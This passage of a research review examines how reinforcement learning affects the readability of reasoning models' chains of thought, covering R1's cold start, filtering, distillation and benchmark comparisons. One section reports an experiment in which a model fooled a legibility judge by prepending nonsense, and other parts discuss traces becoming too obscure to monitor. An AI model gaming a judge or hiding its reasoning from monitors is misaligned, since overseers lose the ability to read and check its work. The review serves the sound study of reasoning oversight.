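In one published trace from late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out how many weeks someone earning $80 a week must babysit to afford an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. It still wrote that 800 − 240 = 560 and that 560 / 80 = 7, but it scattered fragments of code, emoji and bits of Korean, Thai and Arabic around these steps, so a person could extract the reasoning only with some difficulty.

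*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that some junk tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several runs with different random seeds. The researchers suspect that the original model may be predisposed to settle on these tokens, but they have not tested this. They also compared models trained at temperatures of 1 and 1.5, sampling both at 1, and found that the model trained at 1 produced less readable reasoning on problems it got wrong. They tentatively suggest that training at a high temperature first teaches a model to make its good tokens much more probable, which makes odd ones less likely at ordinary temperatures.

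In another set of runs, the researchers reversed the KL penalty to reward the model for moving away from its starting point. The model usually solved the problem in plain English and then repeated symbols for hundreds of tokens, rather than developing a private language. The repetition let it diverge easily without spoiling the answer. When the researchers asked a model why it had repeated a phrase, it mostly went back over the problem. At a temperature of 0.3, models often stayed fully readable to the end of training despite the same incentive, perhaps because they rarely sampled text strange enough for training to reinforce.

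Length budgets hurt the reasoning more than the language. In one run, the researchers gradually lowered the budget over 30,000 problems until the model was writing about 180 tokens per answer. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text remained generally legible. By contrast, the reader who trained a model on forecasting questions found that long targets made the language break down. That model wrote normally with a target of about 600 tokens, strangely at 1,000 and in complete nonsense at 1,600. Its traces had been getting shorter on their own, apparently because the questions were too hard for it to reason about productively.

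The SPAR researchers proposed a more rigorous test of whether the nonsense is useful, but had not run it. They would fine-tune one copy of the original model on the traces as written and another on the same traces with the nonsense removed, then compare the two copies' accuracy.

### Rewarding unreadable reasoning

A more extreme experiment removed any doubt about the incentive. For *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a researcher trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model to solve competition mathematics and rewarded it for reasoning that did not look like mathematics or English. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated each trace for illegibility from 0 to 1. In the main runs, a response in the right format earned

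0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness)

with correctness equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A fully readable correct solution therefore earned 0.5, meaningless text with a wrong answer earned 1.5, and unreadable reasoning with a right answer earned 2.5.

The model fooled the first judge by writing a long stretch of nonsense before an ordinary solution, which earned the whole trace a high illegibility score. The researcher then used a stronger judge that picked out the lines most like normal mathematics and rated only those. With this judge, the model never found reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. It wrote almost the same empty phrases for every problem, and its accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained to answer without reasoning. The longest runs lasted roughly 4,000 steps, or about a billion tokens.

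Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model happens to try. This model could get a reward of 1.5 by writing nonsense, but to reach 2.5 it had to discover a working code by chance. The researcher also started the run from a checkpoint that had been trained for 50 steps to be illegible, which may have made useful reasoning harder to recover. In a different run, where wrong answers received no reward, the model kept writing ordinary mathematics and raised its illegibility score slightly by repeating the last line many times.

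This is mildly reassuring for a developer who begins with readable data. If a small model cannot develop useful unreadable reasoning when rewarded for it, it is unlikely to do so under a reward that ignores wording. The result does not extend easily to large models, which have learned more languages, abbreviations and codes. The researcher did not try a full range of training settings against the stronger judge and advises taking the negative result "with a big grain of salt". One commenter expects a model would need to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to develop useful unreadable reasoning.

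### Is the released R1 readable?

Experiments on small models don't show how readable R1 itself turned out to be. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models on graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4o to judge legibility. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their traces, then wrote coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. The problem tended to get worse on harder questions and later in a trace.

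R1's average illegibility score was 4.30, only slightly better than R1-Zero's 4.59. If these scores are taken at face value, the cold start, the filter on 600,000 examples and the language reward together barely improved readability.

But R1's weights are public, and many companies host copies. Jose had used R1 through a service that forwards requests to these companies, and every request had gone to one called Targon. Another researcher later repeated the experiment with the same code and the same 100 questions, sampling three answers to each, but used a host called Novita.

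| Result for R1 | Original run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On Jose's scale, a score of 3 means that some of the text is condensed, and traces become hard to monitor above about 5. Almost none of Novita's traces reached that level. On the questions where Targon's traces were least readable, 78% of its answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. This difference suggests that Targon was at fault, because Novita's version probably would not have solved more problems if Targon had been running R1 correctly and Novita had somehow cleaned up the text. Nobody has established what went wrong at Targon.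 Both hosts seem to have stored the weights at the same reduced precision, so reduced precision alone does not explain the problem.

Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, leaving some of the paper's claims without good evidence. Jose also acknowledged that the judge had marked down some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, and that each host's accuracy should have been tested first.

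Jose still defends the finding that models make some use of unreadable text. The main evidence comes from QwQ, and Jose thinks, without much confidence, that its results depend less on the host. When Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and forced an immediate answer, accuracy fell by 53%. The cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later and gave the model less room to work, so the drop can't be attributed to losing the illegible text alone. In a separate test with 100 answers to each question, the legibility of QwQ's reasoning had almost no overall correlation with whether its answer was right. Unreadable text may therefore be better than stopping early but no better than readable text.

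So R1's traces seem to be mostly readable when a competent host runs the model. It is much less clear how much DeepSeek-AI's methods improved them, because the rerun did not include R1-Zero and the original comparison is no longer reliable. The results also can't be checked against an official version, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service.

### Raw traces from other companies

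Developers of closed models can read far more of their models' reasoning than outsiders can. OpenAI stated in 2026 that its models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might not last. Published fragments are less readable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* reproduces part of a GPT-5 trace, from an evaluation by the research organization METR, in which broken quotation marks alternate with phrases such as "Ear illusions". The paper also cites 2026 work by Panfilov and colleagues, who found that the internal reasoning of leading models contained text people could not read.

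A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours* quotes test results from the documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. The evaluation group Apollo found that about 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. In a 6,000-token trace, that is about 33 tokens instead of one. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. Another participant reports that the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary web text.

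These figures are consistent with OpenAI's statement, since a trace with 33 foreign tokens in 6,000 can still be easy to follow. An English word that appears thousands of times more often than normal is a stronger sign than foreign tokens that a term has taken on a new use.

Participants in the same discussion disagree about why some companies' models are so much more legible than o3. One thinks those models may simply have begun reinforcement learning from a good starting point and stayed readable as training continued, which is essentially the argument for cold-start data. Another suspects that the developers deliberately or accidentally put optimization pressure on the reasoning traces during training.

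The evidence from Anthropic's models is inconclusive. According to the first commenter, Anthropic has said that from Claude 4.5 onwards it stopped directly rewarding or penalizing the content of traces, but still fine-tuned these models on traces from earlier ones. If their reasoning stayed readable, those earlier traces may have been enough to keep it so. The second commenter replies that pressure may have accidentally leaked into the traces in all of Anthropic's models. Users' impressions are also weak evidence, because users may not see the raw trace. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, quoted in a reply to the forum post *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, the company summarizes longer reasoning.

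Some participants in the discussion similarly speculate that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces, which could have passed on o3's odd vocabulary. One suggests that OpenAI may have filtered those traces for legibility first but found too few clean ones, because almost every o3 trace contains something strange. Nobody outside the company can check whether this happened. If it did, a model can inherit an unreadable style from its training examples as easily as a readable one.

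## Repeating the supervised rounds in other training pipelines

A developer who expects a model's early readability to fade during reinforcement learning can repeat the filtering and fine-tuning, mix supervised training into reinforcement learning, finish with a supervised stage, or stop reinforcement learning before the text has changed much. Researchers tried some of these remedies on small conversational models before reasoning models existed, and measured the effect on the language. Few developers of reasoning models have published such measurements.

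### Early remedies for language drift

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) paired two small translation models. The first translated a French sentence into English, and the second translated that English into German. Each model learned from human translations before the two trained together to produce better German. Nothing in this joint training depended on the quality of the English, so the English played much the same part as a reasoning trace between a question and its answer.

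Such pairs tend to drift away from normal English. In earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite, one model shortened "is it a cat?" to "is cat?", and another used "an old teaching" to mean "an old man". Lu and colleagues' own models repeated full stops and invented words such as "cfighting".

Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, alternates task training with imitation. Each round begins by copying the current model, the student, to create a teacher. The teacher trains on the task for a limited number of steps, so the German improves while the English starts to drift. The teacher then translates French sentences into English, always choosing the most probable next word, and the student learns to reproduce these translations through supervised fine-tuning. Before the next round, the German translator adapts to the student's English.

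The student keeps its weights from round to round because Lu and colleagues wanted to preserve its progress on the task. Classic iterated learning, a method from research on how human languages evolve, uses a new learner each time. R1's pipeline also discards the trained weights and retrains from the base model.

They compared it with mixing the two kinds of training at every step, which minimises

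task loss + α × supervised loss

The supervised loss measures how well the model still predicts human translations, and α sets its weight. The table gives changes in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Before joint training, the pair scored 15.7 for German and 29.4 for English.

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Task training alone | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| English translator frozen | +5.3 | No change |
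| Mixed loss, α = 0.1 | +11.8 | Fell |
| Mixed loss, α = 1 | +11.7 | Preserved |
| Mixed loss, α = 5 | +9.0 | Preserved |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | Preserved |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German without degrading the English. In most rounds, the student's English also scored as more natural than its teacher's under a separate language model, although the student had learned only from the teacher's text. This is partly because the teacher's text contains only the word it considers most probable at each step. If the teacher gives the standard word a 70% probability in some context and an invented word 30%, the student sees only the standard word. If the invented word reaches 60%, the student sees only that, so task training must stop while the standard word is still more probable. In a simpler game with an artificial language, Lu and colleagues found that task phases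 of intermediate length worked best.

The protection lasted only as long as the rounds continued. When the researchers stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with ordinary task training, the English score immediately began to fall, while the German score kept improving. This closely resembles the way the effect of a cold start wears off, and it suggests that the effect of one more round of filtering would wear off too.

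In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found a different weakness in mixed training. The English held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. A larger α only delayed the collapse, and it lowered the German score. When the collapse came, the two losses began to pull the model's weights in opposite directions, perhaps because the supervised examples came from a general corpus while the task used image captions. Using the mixed loss during the teacher's task phase, then imitation as before, prevented the collapse and gave the best English of all.

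A developer could do the same with a reasoning model by adding curated traces to each reinforcement learning step. The translation results suggest that the curated problems should resemble the ones the model is learning to solve. Otherwise the supervised and reinforcement learning may conflict, and the language may collapse late in a run that had looked safe.

### How far the comparison carries over

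The translation models were small recurrent networks that handled one sentence at a time, far simpler than a model that writes thousands of tokens about a proof. A good English translation of a French sentence also helps the second model write good German. On a hard problem, the most readable reasoning may not be the most accurate. If it isn't, each phase of reinforcement learning will train the model away from the readable reasoning that the next imitation phase teaches.

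Reasoning models may also drift more easily in one respect, because the same weights write and read the trace. When a translator gives a word a new meaning, a second network has to learn it.

The number of rounds differs too. In the artificial-language game, Lu and colleagues switched to imitation after every 1,000 steps of task training, while R1 had a single large round of filtering and retraining between two long stretches of reinforcement learning. The early experiments support frequent short rounds much more directly than a single large round.

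### What repeated filtering misses

In a repeated version of R1's method, samples from the latest reinforcement learning checkpoint enter the filter, and the fine-tuned model that comes out starts the next round. Suppose that each stretch of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of an unreadable trace by g. As an earlier section showed, the filter multiplies those odds by f/t, where f and t are the chances that an unreadable and a readable trace pass. If fine-tuning reproduces the accepted text exactly, one full round multiplies the odds by

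g × f/t

With f = 0.1 and t = 0.9, unreadable text becomes rarer as long as g is below 9. But if the filter cannot detect a defect, f equals t and the filter does not offset g. If 1% of traces use a word with a private meaning and the odds of that use double each round, about 24% of traces would contain it after five rounds. Repeating the same filter could therefore produce traces that look cleaner each time while the meanings of their words continue to shift. Developers would need to look for new defects between rounds as well as reapply the old rules.

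*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes a loop of this kind. The developers of GLM-4.1V-Thinking removed cold-start traces with mixed languages or redundant thought patterns. They also added good samples from reinforcement learning checkpoints to the cold-start set, so that later runs could begin with reasoning patterns found in earlier runs. They did this to make the data more useful and more challenging. The paper does not give the number of rounds.

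Besides relying on the data, they gave a response a low reward during reinforcement learning if its trace or answer contained extensive mixing of Chinese and English or large blocks of repetition. This mattered more because they had dropped the KL penalty. However, their sampling method showed the model fewer questions it had already mastered, and under GRPO a style reward has the most influence on those questions.

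Huawei repeated its supervised rounds before reinforcement learning instead. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from a teacher's solutions in several rounds. In each round, the developers tested the student on every question and mostly chose ones of medium difficulty. They then combined the new weights with the old:

new model = old model + λ × (average of the round's checkpoints − old model)

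If λ is 0.5, the model keeps half of the change. The developers compare this merging with a KL penalty because both keep a model close to its earlier version, but merging acts on the weights regardless of how the text reads. They also preferred the shortest correct trace for each question, which saves tokens but could favour traces that skip steps.

For the cold start itself, Huawei's team generated tens of thousands of traces with varied reasoning patterns and styles, and people helped refine them. The reinforcement learning that followed penalised repetition and bad formatting. When all the answers to a question earned the same reward, the developers removed that question from the update, including its KL penalty. The final stage was supervised fine-tuning, but its purpose was to teach the model to switch between fast answers and slow reasoning, not to improve readability.

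*Pangu Embedded* also describes a repair made while the model is writing. A program looks for repeated phrases and, when it finds a loop, inserts a prewritten passage that begins "Wait, I need to check". This may rescue an otherwise unreadable response, but a reader of the raw text would see first-person reflection that the model did not write.

### Stopping early or relying on a reward

The simplest remedy is to run reinforcement learning for fewer steps, with the usual fine-tuned model and questions, so that the model has less time to drift. But no fixed number of steps is safe for every model. The model in DeepSeek-AI's test drifted slowly over thousands of steps, while the small Llama model had switched from Ukrainian to English by about step 250.

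Stopping early also leaves the hardest problems unsolved. In pilot runs for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, the model reached 90% accuracy on over half of its questions within 200 steps, and further training was mainly useful for the rest. If new skills bring new wording, as *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proposes, drift is also most likely in those later steps.

A developer can also skip the cold start and reward the desired style directly, as in the run that kept the same Llama model reasoning mostly in Ukrainian. The readable examples then come from the model's own samples, so this method works only if the model already writes some readable reasoning.

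A broader reward for natural text can fail to preserve meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) changed the reward in a translation game to include a language model's estimate of how probable each message was. This reduced drift somewhat, but the messages still lost their intended meaning and overused common grammatical words. A loss that tied the messages to images worked best. Most mathematical reasoning has no image to check against, so developers would need another way to test whether a sentence still means what it appears to mean.

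### Finishing with a supervised stage

If supervised training comes last, no outcome reward can degrade the style afterwards. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* gives this some theoretical support. It proves that drift, measured as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output, has a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning but no limit under a pure outcome reward.

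The reason is fairly simple. Let C be the model's average loss on the training distribution when fine-tuning begins, and assume that this loss never rises. Let d be the probability of a particular question and response in that distribution. If the model gives the response probability π, that response alone contributes d × (−log π) to the loss, so

−log π ≤ C/d

The model can't assign arbitrarily low probability to any response that the data might contain. But the limit is very loose. With a loss C of 3,000 for a long trace and d equal to one in a million, −log π could still reach 3 billion. C is also larger if reinforcement learning has already moved the model far from the training text. The proof applies equally to fine-tuning on strange text, as long as the training distribution gives every possible text some probability. A final supervised stage's effect on readability therefore depends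 on the quality of its examples.

Several recent developers have used on-policy distillation as their last stage instead of ordinary fine-tuning. The student writes its own responses, and a teacher model supplies the probabilities that it would have given to each token. In *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a later model in the GLM family, the teachers are checkpoints from earlier stages of the same model's training. The student's advantage for each token is

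log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gives an odd word a probability of 5% and the teacher gives it 0.1%. The word's advantage is log(0.02), or about −3.9, even if the response ends in the right answer. Distillation can therefore correct style in the student's own text one token at a time, which neither cold-start data nor an outcome reward can do.

Distillation can only restore a style that the teacher still has. *GLM-5* describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, and finally distillation to recover skills the model lost along the way. The developers dropped the KL penalty during reasoning training. If the reasoning teacher picked up odd habits at that stage, distillation would reinforce them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher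 "a memory of a previous training stage". The supervised checkpoint is the teacher most likely to be readable, but it is also likely to be the weakest at reasoning.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar ending. DeepSeek-AI first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, each through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then distilled more than ten of them into one model, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its earlier pipeline. The objective is a weighted sum of KL divergences between the student and its teachers. DeepSeek-AI matched teachers to tasks, with the mathematics specialist guiding mathematical reasoning, so the student could inherit that specialist's habits almost unchanged. Having every teacher score every response would suppress habits peculiar to a single specialist, because the best student would then follow the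 weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. With two equally weighted teachers, a word with a 10% chance in one and a 0.01% chance in the other would end up at about 0.3%.

Training also pushed the specialists to compress their reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) had reported that its model needed longer reasoning than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to match its quality. For V4, DeepSeek-AI trained specialists with different length penalties for different levels of effort. At the highest level, DeepSeek-AI adds an instruction to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. This may make a trace more complete, but DeepSeek-AI presents it as a way to increase effort, not readability.

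In an artificial-language game run by Lu and colleagues, long imitation lowered the student's language score when it copied the teacher's full set of probabilities, but did little harm when it learned from the teacher's most probable words. This suggests a further risk, that matching every probability may pass on rare habits that selected text would leave out. DeepSeek-AI also matches probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but it reverses the direction of the KL comparison, which mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, so rare habits may transfer less readily.

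### What developers do, and what they measure

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation between fine-tuning, which sets the reasoning style, and a final stage of reinforcement learning. According to the survey of distillation, smaller models in Qwen3 write responses and learn to match the probabilities of larger Qwen models. The readability of the larger models' reasoning therefore affects the whole family.

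Other developers use the older order. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the e-commerce company Shopee, describes a model that was cold-started on traces from an updated version of R1, then merged with an e-commerce model and trained in two phases of reinforcement learning. The developers removed duplicates, test questions and harmful content from the cold-start data. Researchers at Salesforce and UCLA used an even simpler filter for *Reasoning Curriculum*. They had R1 answer 20,000 mathematics problems and kept 10,000 correct responses. Both teams relied on R1's traces already being readable.

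| Pipeline | Order of training | Stated control on style | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, with samples returned to the cold-start set | Filter and penalty for mixed languages and repetition | Reinforcement learning |
| *Pangu Embedded* | Repeated distillation, cold start, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning for two modes | Human refinement, repetition penalty | Supervised |
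| *Each Prompt Matters* | Cold start, merging, reinforcement learning | Repetition penalty | Reinforcement learning |
| *Reasoning Curriculum* | Cold start, mathematics reinforcement learning, mixed reinforcement learning | None beyond the choice of R1 as teacher | Reinforcement learning |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | Fine-tuning, distillation, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning for reasoning style | Reinforcement learning |
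| *GLM-5* | Fine-tuning, three kinds of reinforcement learning, distillation | Human-written responses as style examples | Distillation |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Specialists through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distillation | None stated for traces | Distillation |

The entry for *GLM-5* mainly concerns the responses that users read. The model's developers added human writing because training on model-written text tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose. They also kept mistakes in the example transcripts for coding and agent tasks but excluded the mistakes from the loss, so the model learned to recover from errors without learning to make them. Rewriting a cold-start trace for smooth prose tends to remove its false starts, and the same technique could preserve them.

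These reports measure capability much more often than readability. *Each Prompt Matters* asserts that the cold start improves interpretability but gives no figure. The GLM team found that reinforcement learning still worked after a noisy cold start but that clean data produced better models, which is a finding about training rather than about whether people could follow the traces. Huawei tested how the difficulty of its distillation data affected accuracy on AIME 2024, which was 45.4% with mostly easy questions and 50.4% with a balanced set. It describes no similar test of how human refinement affected the traces.

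Even the order of the stages often rests on limited evidence. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a pipeline that puts human-preference training last because its reward is the easiest to exploit. The developers say this order worked but they have not shown it to be the best. They also did not track one set of benchmarks through every stage, so they cannot attribute a change in score to any single stage.

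*Reasoning Curriculum* came closest to a useful comparison because the researchers trained the same models with and without a cold start. Adding the cold start before mixed reinforcement learning raised the final average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55.1 to 57.7. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini label reasoning habits, such as checking and backtracking, in the models' traces, but did not have it judge whether the traces were easy to follow.

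## What readable reasoning costs in capability

DeepSeek-AI published test scores for every stage of R1's training, so R1 is the obvious model to check for capability lost to readable reasoning. Just after the cold start, the model solved far fewer competition problems than R1-Zero. By the end of training, it had caught up on one mathematics competition but not on another. How much of either gap comes from readability is hard to tell, because the stages also differ in many other ways.

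### The scores at each stage

*DeepSeek-R1* compares R1-Zero with four versions of R1. Dev1 is the base model after the cold start, and Dev2 is Dev1 after the first round of reinforcement learning. Dev3 is the base model retrained on the 800,000 examples, and R1 is Dev3 after the final round. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
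|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
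| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Dev1 scored 18.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME, and the first round of reinforcement learning recovered 15.0 of them. R1 finished 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero, which is about half a problem on a test of 30. But R1 regained only 20.8 of the 30.1 points lost on CNMO and 5.4 of the 9.7 lost on GPQA Diamond. Any lasting loss of capability from readability in the table would be part of the remaining gaps of 9.3 points on CNMO and 4.3 on GPQA Diamond.

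Scores on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces improved at every stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1-Zero solved 17.1% of hard LiveCodeBench problems, the model trained with the cold start alone solved 23.2%, and R1 solved 34.4%.

The size of the gaps also depends on the version of the paper. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported scores for R1-Zero of 71.0% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond. R1-Zero's scores on MATH500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces were the same as in the later version, and so were R1's scores. On the January figures, R1 was 8.8 points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and only 1.8 behind on GPQA Diamond. This may be why DeepSeek-AI listed better performance as an advantage of cold-start data in that version.

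### Why the drop is not the price of readability

R1-Zero had 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and Dev1 had none, so it is fairer to compare Dev1 with the base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began. Training on a few thousand examples raised that score by 43 points.

DeepSeek-AI attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to its small cold-start dataset. Dev3's results offer some support for this. Like Dev1, Dev3 was trained only by fine-tuning the base model on mostly readable traces, and it scored 78.1% on AIME, so the base model could learn to solve these problems in readable text. But Dev3's data differed in more than size. It covered more kinds of question, and its reasoning traces came from Dev2 instead of R1-Zero.

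The dataset's small size also doesn't explain why Dev1 beat R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces but did worse in mathematics. R1-Zero followed instructions poorly, which may have lowered its programming scores. That is at most a partial explanation, because Dev1 followed instructions much better but still scored lower on the code-editing test Aider-Polyglot (6.7%, against 12.2% for R1-Zero).

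Comparing the finished models has different problems, because their training differed in several ways that could each account for a few points on CNMO. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU hours and R1's took 41,000. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek-AI doubled its length limit late in training, but R1's first round kept the original limit. R1 also learned to write, translate and hold conversations, and its last 400 training steps included rewards for being helpful and harmless. DeepSeek-AI kept that phase short because in a longer run the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

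The comparison assumes that R1 mixes languages less than R1-Zero, which may not be true. Li and colleagues counted language switches in both models' answers to MATH500. Neither model switched on the English version. On a Chinese translation, R1-Zero switched on 10.9% of problems and R1 on 27.1%, although R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language (0.82% against 0.38%). The researchers always took the most probable token, which may have hidden much of R1-Zero's mixing, and they accessed both models through the same forwarding service that had caused trouble in Jose's study. If the counts are roughly right, R1's lower score on GPQA Diamond, an English test, probably has little to do with language mixing.

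### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A clean experiment would fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on readable reasoning traces and the other on unreadable traces with the same questions, reasoning steps and correct answers. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning, including the rewards, length limit and number of steps. The researchers would repeat the procedure several times, because chance can determine a model's style, and would test accuracy at intervals to see whether any gap in accuracy closes.

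Length is hard to control for because replacing shorthand with full sentences usually makes a trace longer, and the extra tokens may help a model reason whether or not a reader needs them. The experiment also needs a definition of readability, since removing foreign words could reduce capability by a quite different amount than spelling out skipped steps. Roytburg and colleagues note that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently.

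DeepSeek-AI's test of the language-consistency reward meets most of these conditions, and it showed only a small loss in programming. But it isolates the effect of a reward, not of curated data. *Reasoning Curriculum* comes closer to isolating the effect of curated data because it gave the same models the same mixed reinforcement learning with and without a cold start.

| Model | Without cold start | With cold start | Benchmarks that improved |
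|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 57.7 | 12 of 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 | 47.0 | 12 of 16 |

The cold start clearly did not lower the final averages. Nearly half of Llama's gain comes from one benchmark that tests predicting a program's output, where the score rose from 23% to 61%, so the overall result is weaker than it looks. In mathematics, Qwen gained 1.2 points on AIME 2024 and 2.0 on MATH500. Both models did slightly worse on one set of logic puzzles and one set of questions about tables.

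The cold-start traces came from R1, a far stronger model than either student, and the researchers filtered them for correct answers, not for readability. The students therefore learned R1's methods along with its style, and the gain from those methods could hide a smaller loss in capability from writing readably. The combined effect is what matters to a developer who can copy a stronger model, but the loss could become visible when a developer is training the strongest model available and has no such teacher.

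### Whether a cold start limits exploration

DeepSeek-AI warns that supervised fine-tuning may impede a model's exploration because human-written answers often omit reflection and verification. This objection applies only partly to R1, whose cold-start traces came mostly from R1-Zero and included both. A subtler risk is that fine-tuning makes the model's usual approach so dominant that others rarely appear. Suppose a base model uses an unusual but effective method in 4% of its answers. A group of sixteen answers then has about a 48% chance of including that method at least once. If a cold start cuts the rate to 0.2%, the chance falls to about 3%, and reinforcement learning can rarely reward the method.

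R1's scores are compatible with this. DeepSeek-AI trained Dev2 until close to convergence, and it still scored below R1-Zero on AIME, CNMO and GPQA Diamond. The lower length limit could explain those lower scores equally well. The earlier finding by Matsutani and colleagues suggests the opposite, since fine-tuning on R1's outputs gave their small models a larger number of distinct correct approaches.

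For some tasks, a cold start makes exploration possible. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for training agents that search the web and use other tools. About half of the papers it covers skipped the cold start for simplicity. The others reported that it made early training more stable and learning faster. One of these papers compared reinforcement learning with and without a cold start for an agent called WebSailor, and the cold-started model performed much better by the end of training. The tasks took so many steps that an untrained model almost never earned a reward.

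These gains come largely from learning to call a search engine in the right format, which has little to do with readable prose. The survey also relies on what researchers chose to report, and developers who skip a cold start seldom measure what they lost. The survey does not establish how long a cold start should last.

The strength of the base model probably decides which effect is larger. DeepSeek-AI first tried pure reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both became repetitive as their answers grew longer. The 671-billion-parameter model learned well with pure reinforcement learning, but so did a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, so size isn't the only factor. A model that rarely succeeds on its own has little exploration to lose, so a cold start should help it most. The gains in *Reasoning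 Curriculum* come from models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and the possible loss from R1, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Reasoning in one language

The best-known evidence that keeping reasoning readable can reduce capability comes from Li and colleagues, who tested QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on MATH500 questions in Chinese. Forcing the model to reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). Without this constraint, it mixed languages on 77.4% of the problems, with about seven switches per problem on average. When the questions were in English, it switched on only 0.6% of them, so there was almost no switching to suppress.

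Some of the switches are obviously useful. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token for this model, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. But the same restriction raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on such problems but switches to English anyway.

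The gains from their classifier for choosing when to switch also varied across benchmarks and trials. The headline gain of 2.92 points was on Gaokao Cloze, where the gain varied by about 2 points between repeated trials. The average gain on MATH500 was 1.62 points. On AIME 2024, the gain ranged from zero to 3.3 points, which is the value of one problem. The researchers acknowledge that blocking tokens outright may itself reduce accuracy.

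They also examined versions of a small model saved during reinforcement learning. Among answers to the same question, those that mixed languages scored better than those in one language, and mixing became more common as training went on. Because the comparison was between answers to the same question, easier questions can't explain the difference. In the two-style model described earlier, this kind of accuracy gap leads training to favour the less readable style.

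Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found much less benefit from mixing. They tested three models distilled from R1 on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. They restricted which scripts the models could use in their reasoning, rather than blocking a language.

| Language of the puzzle | Effect of restricting the reasoning to one script |
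|---|---|
| English, French, Chinese | The language's own script did about as well as no restriction; switching between Latin and Chinese script lowered accuracy |
| Arabic, Hindi, Japanese | The language's own script gave the lowest accuracy; Latin or Chinese script raised it |

Working in a strong language helped on Hindi puzzles, where Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. On these puzzles, letting a model alternate between two strong languages, using both Latin and Chinese script, was no better than limiting it to one of them.

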